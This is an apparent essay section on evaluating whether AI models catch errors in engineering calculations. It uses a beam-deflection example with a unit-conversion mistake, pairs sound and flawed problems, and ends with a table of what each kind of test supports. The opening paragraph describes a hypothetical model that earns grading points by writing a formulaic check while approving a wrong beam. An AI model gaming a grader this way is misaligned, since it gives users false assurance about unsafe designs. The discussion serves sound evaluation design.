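Giving a point for each written check would encourage developers to train models to write more checks. Suppose a half-finished calculation converts 10,000 cm⁴ to 1,000,000,000 mm⁴, ten times the correct value, so Section A appears to sag only 2.5 millimetres. A model that continues the calculation could write "2.5 ≤ 22.2, so the deflection is acceptable". It would earn the point for comparing the right quantities, even though it missed the error and approved the wrong beam.

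The evaluation should give the point for correcting the conversion instead. Each faulty calculation also needs a correct twin, because a model that changes every calculation would otherwise look like an excellent checker. Joint success then means fixing the faulty version and leaving the correct one alone. Yang and Wang wrote 21 such pairs for their easier set. The answer key for each pair identifies the first wrong step, so a program can grade the reply without judging how careful it sounds.

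Planted errors may be easier to find than the errors a model makes itself. Using real mistakes from earlier runs would make the test more representative, but someone would have to identify them first.

### What each kind of test can support

| Test | Conclusion that a high score supports | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge or instruction following | The model knows many facts or follows stated formats | Whether it checks a calculation |
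| Mathematics with final answers | It can carry out difficult derivations from given premises | Whether it questions the premises |
| Sound and flawed pairs | It solves these kinds of problem and rejects these flaws, with this prompt | How it handles other flaws and prompts |
| Step-by-step grading | Its written working contains few errors that the grader can detect | Whether it would notice a flawed problem |
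| Planted errors | It finds and fixes these kinds of error | Whether it finds its own |
| Simulation | Its design meets the programmed limits | Whether the limits are complete |
| Professional assignments with hard constraints | It can produce acceptable deliverables of this type | How it would do on other projects |

General and mathematics benchmarks are still a cheap way to discard weak models before paying engineers to assess the rest, because a model must be able to calculate a deflection of 21.2 millimetres before it can check that figure against a limit.

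They can also help explain a failure. If a model chooses section A, the buyer can give it the deflection formula with the numbers filled in. A wrong result means the model has trouble with the arithmetic. If it gets 25.4, it can do the calculation but either didn't think to do it or didn't act on the result. A sudden drop in a mathematics score after an update is an easy way to notice that something has changed, although a stable score doesn't show that the model rejects flawed problems as often as before.
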